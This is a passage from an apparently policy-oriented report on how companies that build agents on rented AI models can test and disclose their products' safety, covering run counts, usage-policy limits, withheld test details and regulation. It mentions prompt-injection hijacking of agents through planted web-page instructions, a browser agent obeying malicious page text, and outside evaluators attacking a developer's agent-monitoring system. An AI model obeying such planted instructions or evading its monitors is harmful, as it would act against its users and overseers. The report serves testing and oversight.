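The company has no earlier figure for web access. The Forum's brief recommends testing both intended use and deliberate attack, since each reveals risks that the other misses. So the company needs to test ordinary jobs, such as looking up a supplier's address, and jobs in which a web page contains instructions meant to hijack the agent. Small changes in wording can change a result a great deal, so the company should write each planted instruction in several ways. It should also run each task more than once, because an agent that succeeds on average may still fail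 unacceptably often on one kind of job.

### Testing the whole product

Neumann and Singh argue that the parts of a system interact. Some problems therefore appear only when several changes are combined. In a longer run, for instance, the system visits more pages and has more chances to encounter a hidden instruction.

Testing every combination of a larger budget, ten attempts and web access would take eight configurations. The plan needs only five: the developer's configuration, one for each change, and the whole product. If the whole product does much worse than engineers expected from the single-change results, they can remove parts one by one until they find the cause. A company that tested only the whole product would see the bad result without knowing its cause.

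The company should test the product with its own safeguards on, then repeat part of the test with them off. According to the Forum's brief, testing both the system and the underlying model shows how well the safeguards work. If the agent attempts twenty bad payments and a filter stops nineteen, the company knows how much it relies on that filter to prevent bad payments. All of these tests should run in a mock office with invented customers and accounts that hold no money.

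### How many runs are enough?

Before the final test, the company has to decide how high a failure rate it wants to rule out. If each run has a probability *p* of an unauthorised action, the chance that *n* independent runs are all clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, the company needs so many clean runs that a product with a 1% rate would manage them at most 5% of the time:

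(0.99)^*n* ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1.

It therefore needs 299 runs without a single event. For other rates, the same formula gives:

| Rate to rule out, per run | Clean runs needed | Events a month at that rate, with 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 99 | 3,000 |
| 1% | 299 | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 100 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 10 |

At 100,000 runs a month, a 1% failure rate means 1,000 unauthorised actions, or more than 30 a day. A thousand misfiled letters would be a nuisance, but a thousand wrong payments could ruin the company, so it should set a separate target for each kind of unauthorised action.

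If an event occurs, the company can't keep adding runs until the average looks better. A plan that allowed for one event would have needed 473 runs, chosen in advance, to support the same claim. If engineers fix the fault, they have changed the product, and the count of clean runs restarts at zero.

Running the tests may cost less than paying people to read the logs. AISI paid about $10 for a run of 50 million tokens in its cyber tests. At that price, 299 runs of 2 million tokens would cost about $120, though prices differ between models. Reading all 299 logs at ten minutes each would take one person about 50 hours.

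The calculation assumes that the runs are independent. Ten copies working on each of 30 tasks produce 300 runs, but if copies with the same task always behave alike, the company has only 30 independent results. Thirty clean results rule out only rates above about 9.5%. It is safer to use 299 different tasks and count each job, with its ten copies, as one result. The company can then make its claim about jobs, which is what its customers care about.

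The test tasks also need to represent customers' work. If a tenth of real jobs involve suppliers' websites and none of the test jobs do, 299 clean runs are no evidence about that tenth, and more runs of the same test jobs would not help. Attackers make this problem worse because they look for cases where the system fails. A rate measured on planted instructions therefore does not predict how the system will handle next year's attacks.

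A provider can get representative tasks by launching with a few customers, requiring a person to approve every action, and counting the rejections. HubSpot's agent builder requires approval by default, though agents that start automatically can run without it. The count will somewhat understate the agent's errors, since a busy person may approve a wrong payment, but it comes from real invoices and mail.

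### What a provider cannot test for itself

Even a company with enough money and staff will find some tests closed to it. For these it needs something specific from the developer:

| Obstacle | What the company needs | Request it could send |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals hide a dangerous capability | A result | What could the model do with refusals and filters off, and with which tools? |
| The usage policy forbids the test | Special access | May we try to hijack our own agent on a test account? |
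| The test needs restricted expertise | A result | What did your experts find, and who outside the company reviewed it? |
| The model changes behind the interface | Notice of change | How long will this build stay available, and when will you warn us? |
| A test reveals a fault in the model | A contact | Who handles such reports, and how soon will they reply? |

A company that rents a model usually gets it with refusals and filters on. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn that guardrails on a released model can hide its capabilities from outside evaluators, and that request limits may leave them with too few runs for a statistically significant result. The company can ask for a higher request limit during its tests. But normally only the developer, or someone to whom it gives special access, can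 test a rented model without its safeguards, so the company needs their results.

Charnock and colleagues add that a tester who can read the model's reasoning can better tell a refusal from a real inability. Customers often can't see this reasoning in full, and OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) forbid them to bypass safeguards to extract protected reasoning.

Usage policies already restricted testing in 2024, when *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* observed that they generally prohibited inputs that elicit undesirable outputs, even where the law did not. OpenAI's current policies, in force since 20 November 2026, prohibit "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards". They allow model evaluation, benchmarking and product development, as long as nobody uses the outputs to train a competing model.

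The policies do not define unsolicited safety testing. Checking whether an office agent pays the right invoices looks like ordinary product development, while trying to get weapons instructions out of the model looks like what the ban is meant to stop. Planting hijacking instructions in a mock mailbox is harder to classify, because the tester is trying to defeat the model's training to protect customers. A cautious company would ask for permission before testing. OpenAI says it may grant specific partners exceptions case by case, and that these may require written terms and cover only the approved use.

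OpenAI also prohibits customers from automating high-stakes actions in areas such as employment and financial activities without human review. If some of the office agent's payments fall under this rule, the company must add a review step to the product and test whether reviewers catch bad payments.

OpenAI and Anthropic both run programmes that give vetted customers more freedom to do security work. Anthropic's usage policy permits security testing on systems the tester owns or has permission to test. Customers whose work would be blocked by Anthropic's cyber safeguards can apply to the Cyber Verification Program. According to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards*, they can apply through Anthropic's service or the main cloud platforms. Users of a third-party product built on Claude have to go through that product's maker, so a system provider may receive these requests from its customers.

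OpenAI started its equivalent in February 2026. In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced an expansion to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams that defend critical software, along with a version of GPT-5.4 that allows more security work. *Trusted Access for Cyber* still requires participants to follow OpenAI's usage policies, so joining does not by itself give a company permission to attack the safeguards of the model in its product.

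These programmes can also conflict with promises about privacy. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reports that the more permissive models may come with restrictions for customers whose data OpenAI does not retain, especially those who reach the model through a third-party platform. Anthropic requires participants to allow data retention, except for some organisations that are already exempt. If the office-agent company has promised its customers that the developer keeps none of their data, the company may have to test in a separate account that contains only invented documents.

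Other tests need knowledge that a small company can't buy. A firm that sells a laboratory assistant may have no one who can judge whether an answer would help someone make a pathogen, and some of the relevant information is classified. The firm has to rely on the developer's result, preferably with a statement from a government institute that has seen the details. The office-agent company can probably skip this test, because its product adds no biological data or laboratory tools.

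A change of model version affects every provider that rents its model. Charnock and colleagues stress that independent testers need continued access to the same model, even after newer versions appear, to repeat a test. If the developer replaced the 4 May build without telling the office-agent company, the one "result carries over" in the company's comparison would no longer hold. The company needs a fixed version, a retirement date and enough notice to repeat its tests, which means at least three weeks if the tests take that long.

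The company can partly protect itself by running the same 20 tasks every day. Twenty runs are too few to detect a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 2%, but they will quickly show if the model starts using twice as many tokens, which is a good reason to ask the developer what has changed.

OpenAI's *Sharing & publication policy* asks researchers who notice a safety or security problem in a model to report it immediately through its Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program. OpenAI welcomes publications about its models but says it may act to protect users if they concern security or misuse. A provider that wants to publish its hijacking tests should therefore contact OpenAI first.

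### When is the full plan out of proportion?

Most products need only a small part of this plan. Goemans and colleagues write that standard tools and prompting methods are now so common that they do not change how safe the base model is. They expect developers to cover standard scaffolds in their own tests.

A shop might use a chatbot to answer questions about returns. The chatbot makes one attempt at each answer, searches the shop's help pages and can't issue refunds. Comparing this setup with the developer's statement would take about an hour and probably reveal no important difference. The shop should still test the chatbot on a hundred real questions to see how often it invents a rule, and consumer law still applies. But the shop has no reason to raise the token limit in steps or apply for trusted access.

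Any provider can afford the first three steps, and their results show whether the later ones are worth doing. A product needs the later steps if it can do things that are hard to undo, such as sending money or deleting files, or if its tools or budget go well beyond those in the developer's test. The office agent meets both conditions. If the shop let its chatbot issue refunds, it would have to reconsider whether it needs the later steps.

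The full plan is not enough for a few products. Goemans and colleagues suggest that a provider whose system is much more capable than its base model could run evaluations like those of a frontier developer. Such a provider would have to test what an attacker could do with its product, as well as count the product's own mistakes.

### Which providers publish tests of their own products?

Very few system providers publish results of this kind. In the 2025 AI Agent Index, still the latest edition on the project's website, the only agents with their own system cards are ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, all made by model developers.

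Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information about each of the 30 agents and found nothing public for 135 of the 240 entries. Among business agents, the group that includes products like the office agent, 66% of the entries were empty, compared with 44% for chat agents. Capability benchmark scores were public for nine of the 30 agents, often without any safety results.

Some providers publish only partial information about safety. Perplexity makes Comet, a browser with an agent that acts on web pages for its user. The company has published research on defending against prompt injection, but Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation of Comet itself. In 2025, security researchers showed that Comet could treat text on a malicious page as commands. HubSpot reports that PacketLabs ran a penetration test, an authorised attempt to break in, on HubSpot's agent product,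 but HubSpot gives neither the method nor the results. Customers therefore can't tell whether PacketLabs tried to hijack an agent or only to get into the servers.

The index may miss better examples because it favours well-known companies and leaves out specialised products. A thorough published test of a legal assistant, for example, would not appear in it.

A company that has followed the plan can publish much more than this with little extra work. Its records of the deployed configuration, run counts and untested cases fill most of the fields in the specimen statement. Customers need this information, as the company did, because they may change the configuration again, as a law firm does when it connects the office agent to its own archive.

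## Why is information left out, and who else could do the testing?

If the office-agent company asks the model's developer for a test condition that was left out, the developer may have a good reason to refuse. But such reasons mostly concern the test tasks and the methods of attack, and the company can usually compare its product with the test without seeing either.

### Five reasons for withholding

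| Reason | Parts of the statement it affects | What the developer can still give |
|---|---|---|
| Details would help attackers | Tasks and answers, attack methods, known ways past safeguards | Which safeguards were on; how the developer built the tasks |
| Tasks would leak into training data | Wording of the tasks and answers | Number and types of task, a few samples, a result for each task |
| Trade secrets | Scaffold code, instructions used for elicitation | Tools, limits, days of effort |
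| Legal exposure | Untested configurations, unsupported conclusions | The same facts, worded as warnings |
| Release schedule | Trend at larger budgets, repeated runs | A dated entry that reads "not yet tested" |

None of these reasons justifies leaving out the model version, the safeguards in force, the token limit or the number of attempts.

The case for secrecy is clearest when a test deals with weapons. To test whether a model can help someone make a weapon, a developer may need detailed questions with correct answers, and publishing them would give everyone the answers. ISED adds that a full account of how testers got past a model's refusals would be a step-by-step guide for doing the same. It recommends that evaluators describe how they created and checked the dataset, possibly with invented examples.

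A developer could extend this argument to its list of untested configurations, because an attacker might try those first. An entry such as "web access, email, parallel copies" would be of little help to an attacker, since any customer can think of those. But an entry that named a kind of disguised message the developer had never tried against its filters would belong in a confidential version. Token limits are less sensitive. AISI publishes the token budgets it uses in its cyberattack tests, so a developer would struggle to argue that publishing the limit used in a clerical test is dangerous.

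Hiding a few test tasks may not keep a test useful, because developers can train later models on new questions based on the published ones. ISED therefore thinks evaluators have to withhold a large share of a test, though how large is still debated. The withheld tasks can also help show whether a later model trained on the published ones. Suppose a developer published 40 of its 200 tasks, chosen at random, and a later model completed 38 of those 40 (95%) but only 128 of the other 160 (80%). Chance would seldom produce a gap that wide, so the model had probably trained on the published tasks. The developer can keep the tasks' wording secret and still publish a result for every task, labelled by type, such as "invoice" or "file clean-up".

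Trade secrets are a real concern for developers. A developer may spend months on the scaffold and instructions that get the best out of its model, and a competitor could copy them in an afternoon. Charnock and colleagues see a risk that even outside testers, who may work for several developers, could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. But the office-agent company only needs to know that the test had a shell, file tools, 200,000 tokens and one attempt. A developer can disclose that without sharing its code, and a competitor would learn almost nothing from it.

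Withholding information is harder to accept when a company decides case by case what to withhold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's promise to publish its evaluations while taking care to protect "commercially sensitive information". The reviewers gave the company 75% for its commitments to share results and asked for more detail on how it would decide what to redact.

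Lawyers worry instead that a disclosure could be used against the developer. Suppose the office agent reads a fraudulent web page and pays the fraudster. If the developer had written that it never tested web access, the customer's lawyer could quote that statement as proof that the developer knew about the gap.

Some evidence suggests that such worries keep information out of reports. For *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten people from organisations that develop models. One said that companies don't report environmental effects because they "don't want to make themselves look bad". Another said that companies often run evaluations only if they help sell a product, affect business metrics or are required by regulation. The researchers count legal and reputational risk among the barriers to reporting. But ten interviews about subjects such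 as bias and energy use cannot show how often lawyers remove test conditions from model cards.

The sentence that worries the lawyer is also a warning, so a developer that had told the office-agent company about the gap could argue that it took reasonable care and that the company added the browser knowing the risk. It could not argue this if it had stayed silent. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) points out that a contract between the two companies can also affect who is liable. Reuel and colleagues favour safe harbours, which protect people who report in good faith. Such protection, if it excluded false statements, would make it less risky for a developer to admit what it had not tested.

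Some developers may leave information out because it is embarrassing. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), which concerns models that developers use inside their own companies, notes that developers may be reluctant to publish stress tests that point to weak safeguards. A customer can't tell from an empty field whether the developer was embarrassed or cautious, so the developer should give its reason for leaving the field empty.

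Release schedules limit how much testing anyone can do. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, and that longer evaluations take up the developer's staff and can delay a launch. These are good reasons to skip a test, but not to hide that it was skipped, since writing "web access not tested" takes a few seconds. Testing at three budgets takes much longer, but the developer can add those results after release, just as developers already correct their cards.

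### Who should see the withheld details?

A developer can publish most of a statement, give some details to customers under contract, and show the most dangerous details only to authorities. The office-agent company might sign a confidentiality agreement and receive the failure rate for each task and examples of web pages that had hijacked the model. The developer would show the weapons questions only to a government institute.

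Anthropic has already shared confidential material in a similar way with METR, an outside evaluator. For METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage work, Anthropic provided existing internal documents and answered written and spoken questions. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* proposes that developers expand such arrangements. Sharing existing documents saves the developer from writing a new report, but a developer with thousands of customers can't answer questions from all of them. It could instead give small customers a standard file to read after they log in and accept a standard agreement.

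If developers can put information in a confidential version, they may leave too much out of the public one. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes a safeguard for reports by outside evaluators. The developer reads the report before publication and has a narrow right to remove sensitive information. The evaluator keeps editorial control, so the developer can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. The evaluator also tells readers whether any removal matters to the conclusions.

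A developer could mark the gaps in its own statement in the same way, with a note such as "Attack instructions withheld; available to a government institute; no effect on the 3% result." The claim that the result is unaffected would be more credible if the institute confirmed it.

### How information changes along the chain

Even complete information can mislead by the time it reaches the last company in a chain. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) examines this problem using the example of a hiring tool. One company's model reads scanned documents, another extracts the text, a third predicts how good a candidate is, and the last recommends whether to hire. The hiring tool's maker must explain each decision, but it can probe only its own model, so it has to combine its own explanation with those its suppliers pass on.

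An explanation here is a table of numbers, *W*, that estimates how much a model's output changes when each input changes slightly. For a model *g* and an input *z*, the best table is the one that minimises the average of

‖*g*(*z* + *δu*) − *g*(*z*) − *W*ᵀ*u*‖²

over many random changes *u*, where *δ* sets how small the changes are. Each company estimates its table from a limited number of queries, so each table is slightly wrong. The maker of the hiring tool combines them by multiplication, following the chain rule of calculus, and this can magnify the errors.

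For *d* models in a single line, Hopkins and colleagues prove, under some simplifying assumptions, that the expected squared error of the final explanation is at most

*a*^(*d*−1) × *e* + *b* × (1 + *a* + … + *a*^(*d*−2)).

Here *e* is the error at the start of the chain, and *a* and *b* depend on the models and on how noisy the estimates are. With invented values of *a* = 2, *b* = 1 and *e* = 1, the limit is 3 for two models, 7 for three and 31 for five. If *a* is below 1, the error does not grow this rapidly.

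The researchers then ran simulations with small neural networks trained on artificial data and arranged in trees of different depths and widths. They compared the combined explanation with one computed with access to the whole system, using 100 inputs in each of 50 trials. The deeper or wider the tree, the more the two explanations differed in direction. A rejected applicant who followed the combined explanation would also have had to change more about the application to get a different decision.

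Hopkins and colleagues think their result means that companies should be careful when passing along information of any kind, but they tested numerical explanations, not model cards, and no human readers took part. Five companies can copy a token limit of 200,000 without changing it, but conclusions are more easily distorted because each company bases its own on the previous one. The developer might find a 3% failure rate without web access, the office-agent company might advertise "a low error rate", and a law firm might then assure its clients that the agent is reliable. The clients would be better off if each company passed on the original statement along with its own.

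A provider that fully understands a limitation may still be unable to fix it. In a second case study, Hopkins and colleagues looked at companies that fine-tune a model whose developer had trained it to meet a fairness condition. They found that such a company can undo the condition, but does worse on its other aims as a result.

### Unchecked claims and readers without time

The developer writes the statement about its own model, and often nobody repeats the test. Suppose the true rate of unauthorised actions is 3%, and the developer runs its 200 tasks five times and publishes only the best run. That run would typically have about three unauthorised actions, a rate of 1.5%. Every number in the statement could be accurate, and readers would still think the risk was half what it is.

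Outside checks are rare for finished products too. Staufer and colleagues found no information about third-party testing for 23 of the 30 agents in their index.

Reports by outsiders tend to give more detail. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues scored reports on social impacts from 0 to 3, and developers' own reports averaged 0.77, against 2.64 for third-party evaluations. The true gap is probably smaller, because the researchers found many of the third-party studies by searching for these subjects, while a developer's report scored zero on any subject it omitted. The scores also measure disclosure, not accuracy. Customers can catch a false claim more easily when a statement is scoped, because they have the conditions needed to repeat part of the test.

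Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) argue in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* that one report can't satisfy everyone, because investors, governments, researchers and customers make different decisions. Wallace works for Partnership on AI, which has published its own disclosure recommendations, and Allison-Hope consults for it. They add that the importance of a piece of information depends partly on the reader's expertise. An engineer at the office-agent company can act on a token limit, but a dentist who buys the agent to handle invoices probably can't, and will need someone else to have tested the agent.

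### Who else could do the testing?

| Arrangement | Main cost | Supporters | Does it replace the developer's statement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers test standard scaffolds and larger budgets | Computing and staff time before release | Goemans and colleagues | No; customers must know which set-ups the tests covered |
| Providers of much more capable products run frontier-style evaluations | Specialist staff and access to the model | Goemans and colleagues | No; the provider needs the base model's results for comparison |
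| Independent evaluators test models, products or company practices | Fees, security measures, the developer's staff time | Charnock and colleagues | Partly; they can replace the developer's word on what they check |
| Developers re-test after release | Testing for as long as customers use the model | Goemans and colleagues | No; it leads to a newer statement |
| Regulators place duties on companies that modify models | Compliance and enforcement | Williams and colleagues, for a small group of companies | No; those companies need the developer's information to comply |

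Developers could test standard set-ups at moderate expense. AISI paid $10 for a run of 50 million tokens, and at that price 200 tasks with ten attempts each would cost $20,000. But ten features that customers can switch on or off produce 1,024 combinations, and testing them all would cost about $20 million, not including the cost of reading the logs. Developers therefore have to choose the common combinations. Williams and colleagues suggest that developers also allow a "buffer", a safety margin for changes that customers are likely to make, and say when a customer's changes have probably exceeded it. The office-agent company could use that information immediately.

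When a product adds a lot of capability, Goemans and colleagues consider the system provider best placed to take at least some of the responsibility. But the provider first has to know that its product does this. Suppose its coding agent solves 70% of a set of tasks and the developer reports 40% for the bare model. The provider can't tell how much of the gain comes from its own software unless the developer also reports the token limit it used.

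Independent evaluators have recently gained much closer access to developers. In March 2026, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents, and METR found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. They couldn't query the model involved and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host more such assessments, in which outsiders get access similar to an employee's. Charnock and colleagues want the assessments to run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every three months.

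These assessments cover the developers' internal use of AI, so the dentist can't learn from them whether the office agent pays invoices correctly. An evaluator with the same access could, in principle, check a published test result against the developer's logs and see whether the developer had reported only the best of five runs.

An evaluator hired by the office-agent company would see much less. In their earlier paper on outside access, Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. Black-box access covers a model's answers and sometimes its reasoning, grey-box access covers some of its internal workings, and white-box access covers all of them. A company that rents a model usually has only black-box access, so it can't offer its evaluator more. Reuel and colleagues found that outside evaluators concentrate on the most prominent models, so the office-agent company would probably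 also have to pay for the work.

Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers watch agent benchmarks, code-sharing sites and social media for techniques that call for a re-test after release. Re-test results will always come some time after a technique is discovered, and the re-test will help only if the developer tells customers what has changed.

### Duties for companies that modify models

Williams and colleagues define a "downstream developer" as anyone who fine-tunes or otherwise modifies somebody else's model, including with a scaffold. The office-agent company therefore counts as one, although its scaffold would not make it a model provider under EU law. They compare three approaches:

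- A regulator can place duties directly on downstream developers, which allows it to act against a risky modification. But compliance could drive small companies out of the market, and they may know too little about the model to find the risks.
- It can require the original developers to limit the risks from modifications. Far fewer companies would fall under the rules, but developers can't foresee every modification and might ban harmless ones.
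- It can issue voluntary guidance or clarify how the law on negligence applies. This is the lightest approach, but companies can ignore guidance, and people who suffer harm may struggle to prove who was at fault.

Their recommendation is to issue guidance now and to cover modifications in any rules for the original developers. Duties on downstream developers would come later, if harm from modified models made them necessary, and would apply only to some companies. Williams and colleagues sketch three questions for identifying them:

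1. Do the rules already cover the original model?
2. Has the company knowingly changed the model's safeguards in a significant way?
3. Does it have another reason to believe that its changes could create an unacceptable risk?

A company would have duties if the answer to the first question and at least one of the others was yes. It would have to register with the authority and show that its changes don't raise the risk to an unacceptable level or that it has dealt with the risk. It could do this partly by showing that the original developer's safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use, still holds. That would require knowing what the developer had assumed and tested.

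The third question depends even more directly on the developer's documents, because one possible reason is an explicit warning in them. A scoped statement could then help determine which companies must register. Developers would have to choose their warnings more carefully, though some might warn against everything to leave the responsibility to their customers.

### Are there too many providers to oversee?

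The obvious objection to overseeing system providers is that they are too numerous and too varied. According to Williams and colleagues, Microsoft's service for building on OpenAI's models grew from more than 1,000 organisations in early 2023 to more than 18,000 by the end of that year. They also found "surprisingly scarce" evidence of downstream developers causing concrete harm, though they note that harm is difficult to trace to a particular modification. A regulator could spend most of its budget on low-risk companies, like the shop whose chatbot answers questions about returns.

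Goemans and colleagues accept that the number and variety of providers are problems, and that spreading oversight across many kinds of organisation too early could waste resources and produce a patchwork of rules. But they would leave most providers alone, and they don't expect every proposal to work immediately. They want people to prepare now because a government that waits until model-level rules have clearly failed will have nothing ready to replace or supplement them.

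This is a good argument for preparing, but the regulator would still have to find the few providers that matter. If one in a hundred of those 18,000 organisations had to register, the regulator would have a manageable 180 companies to oversee, but it would also be relying on the other 17,820 to judge correctly that the rules don't apply to them.
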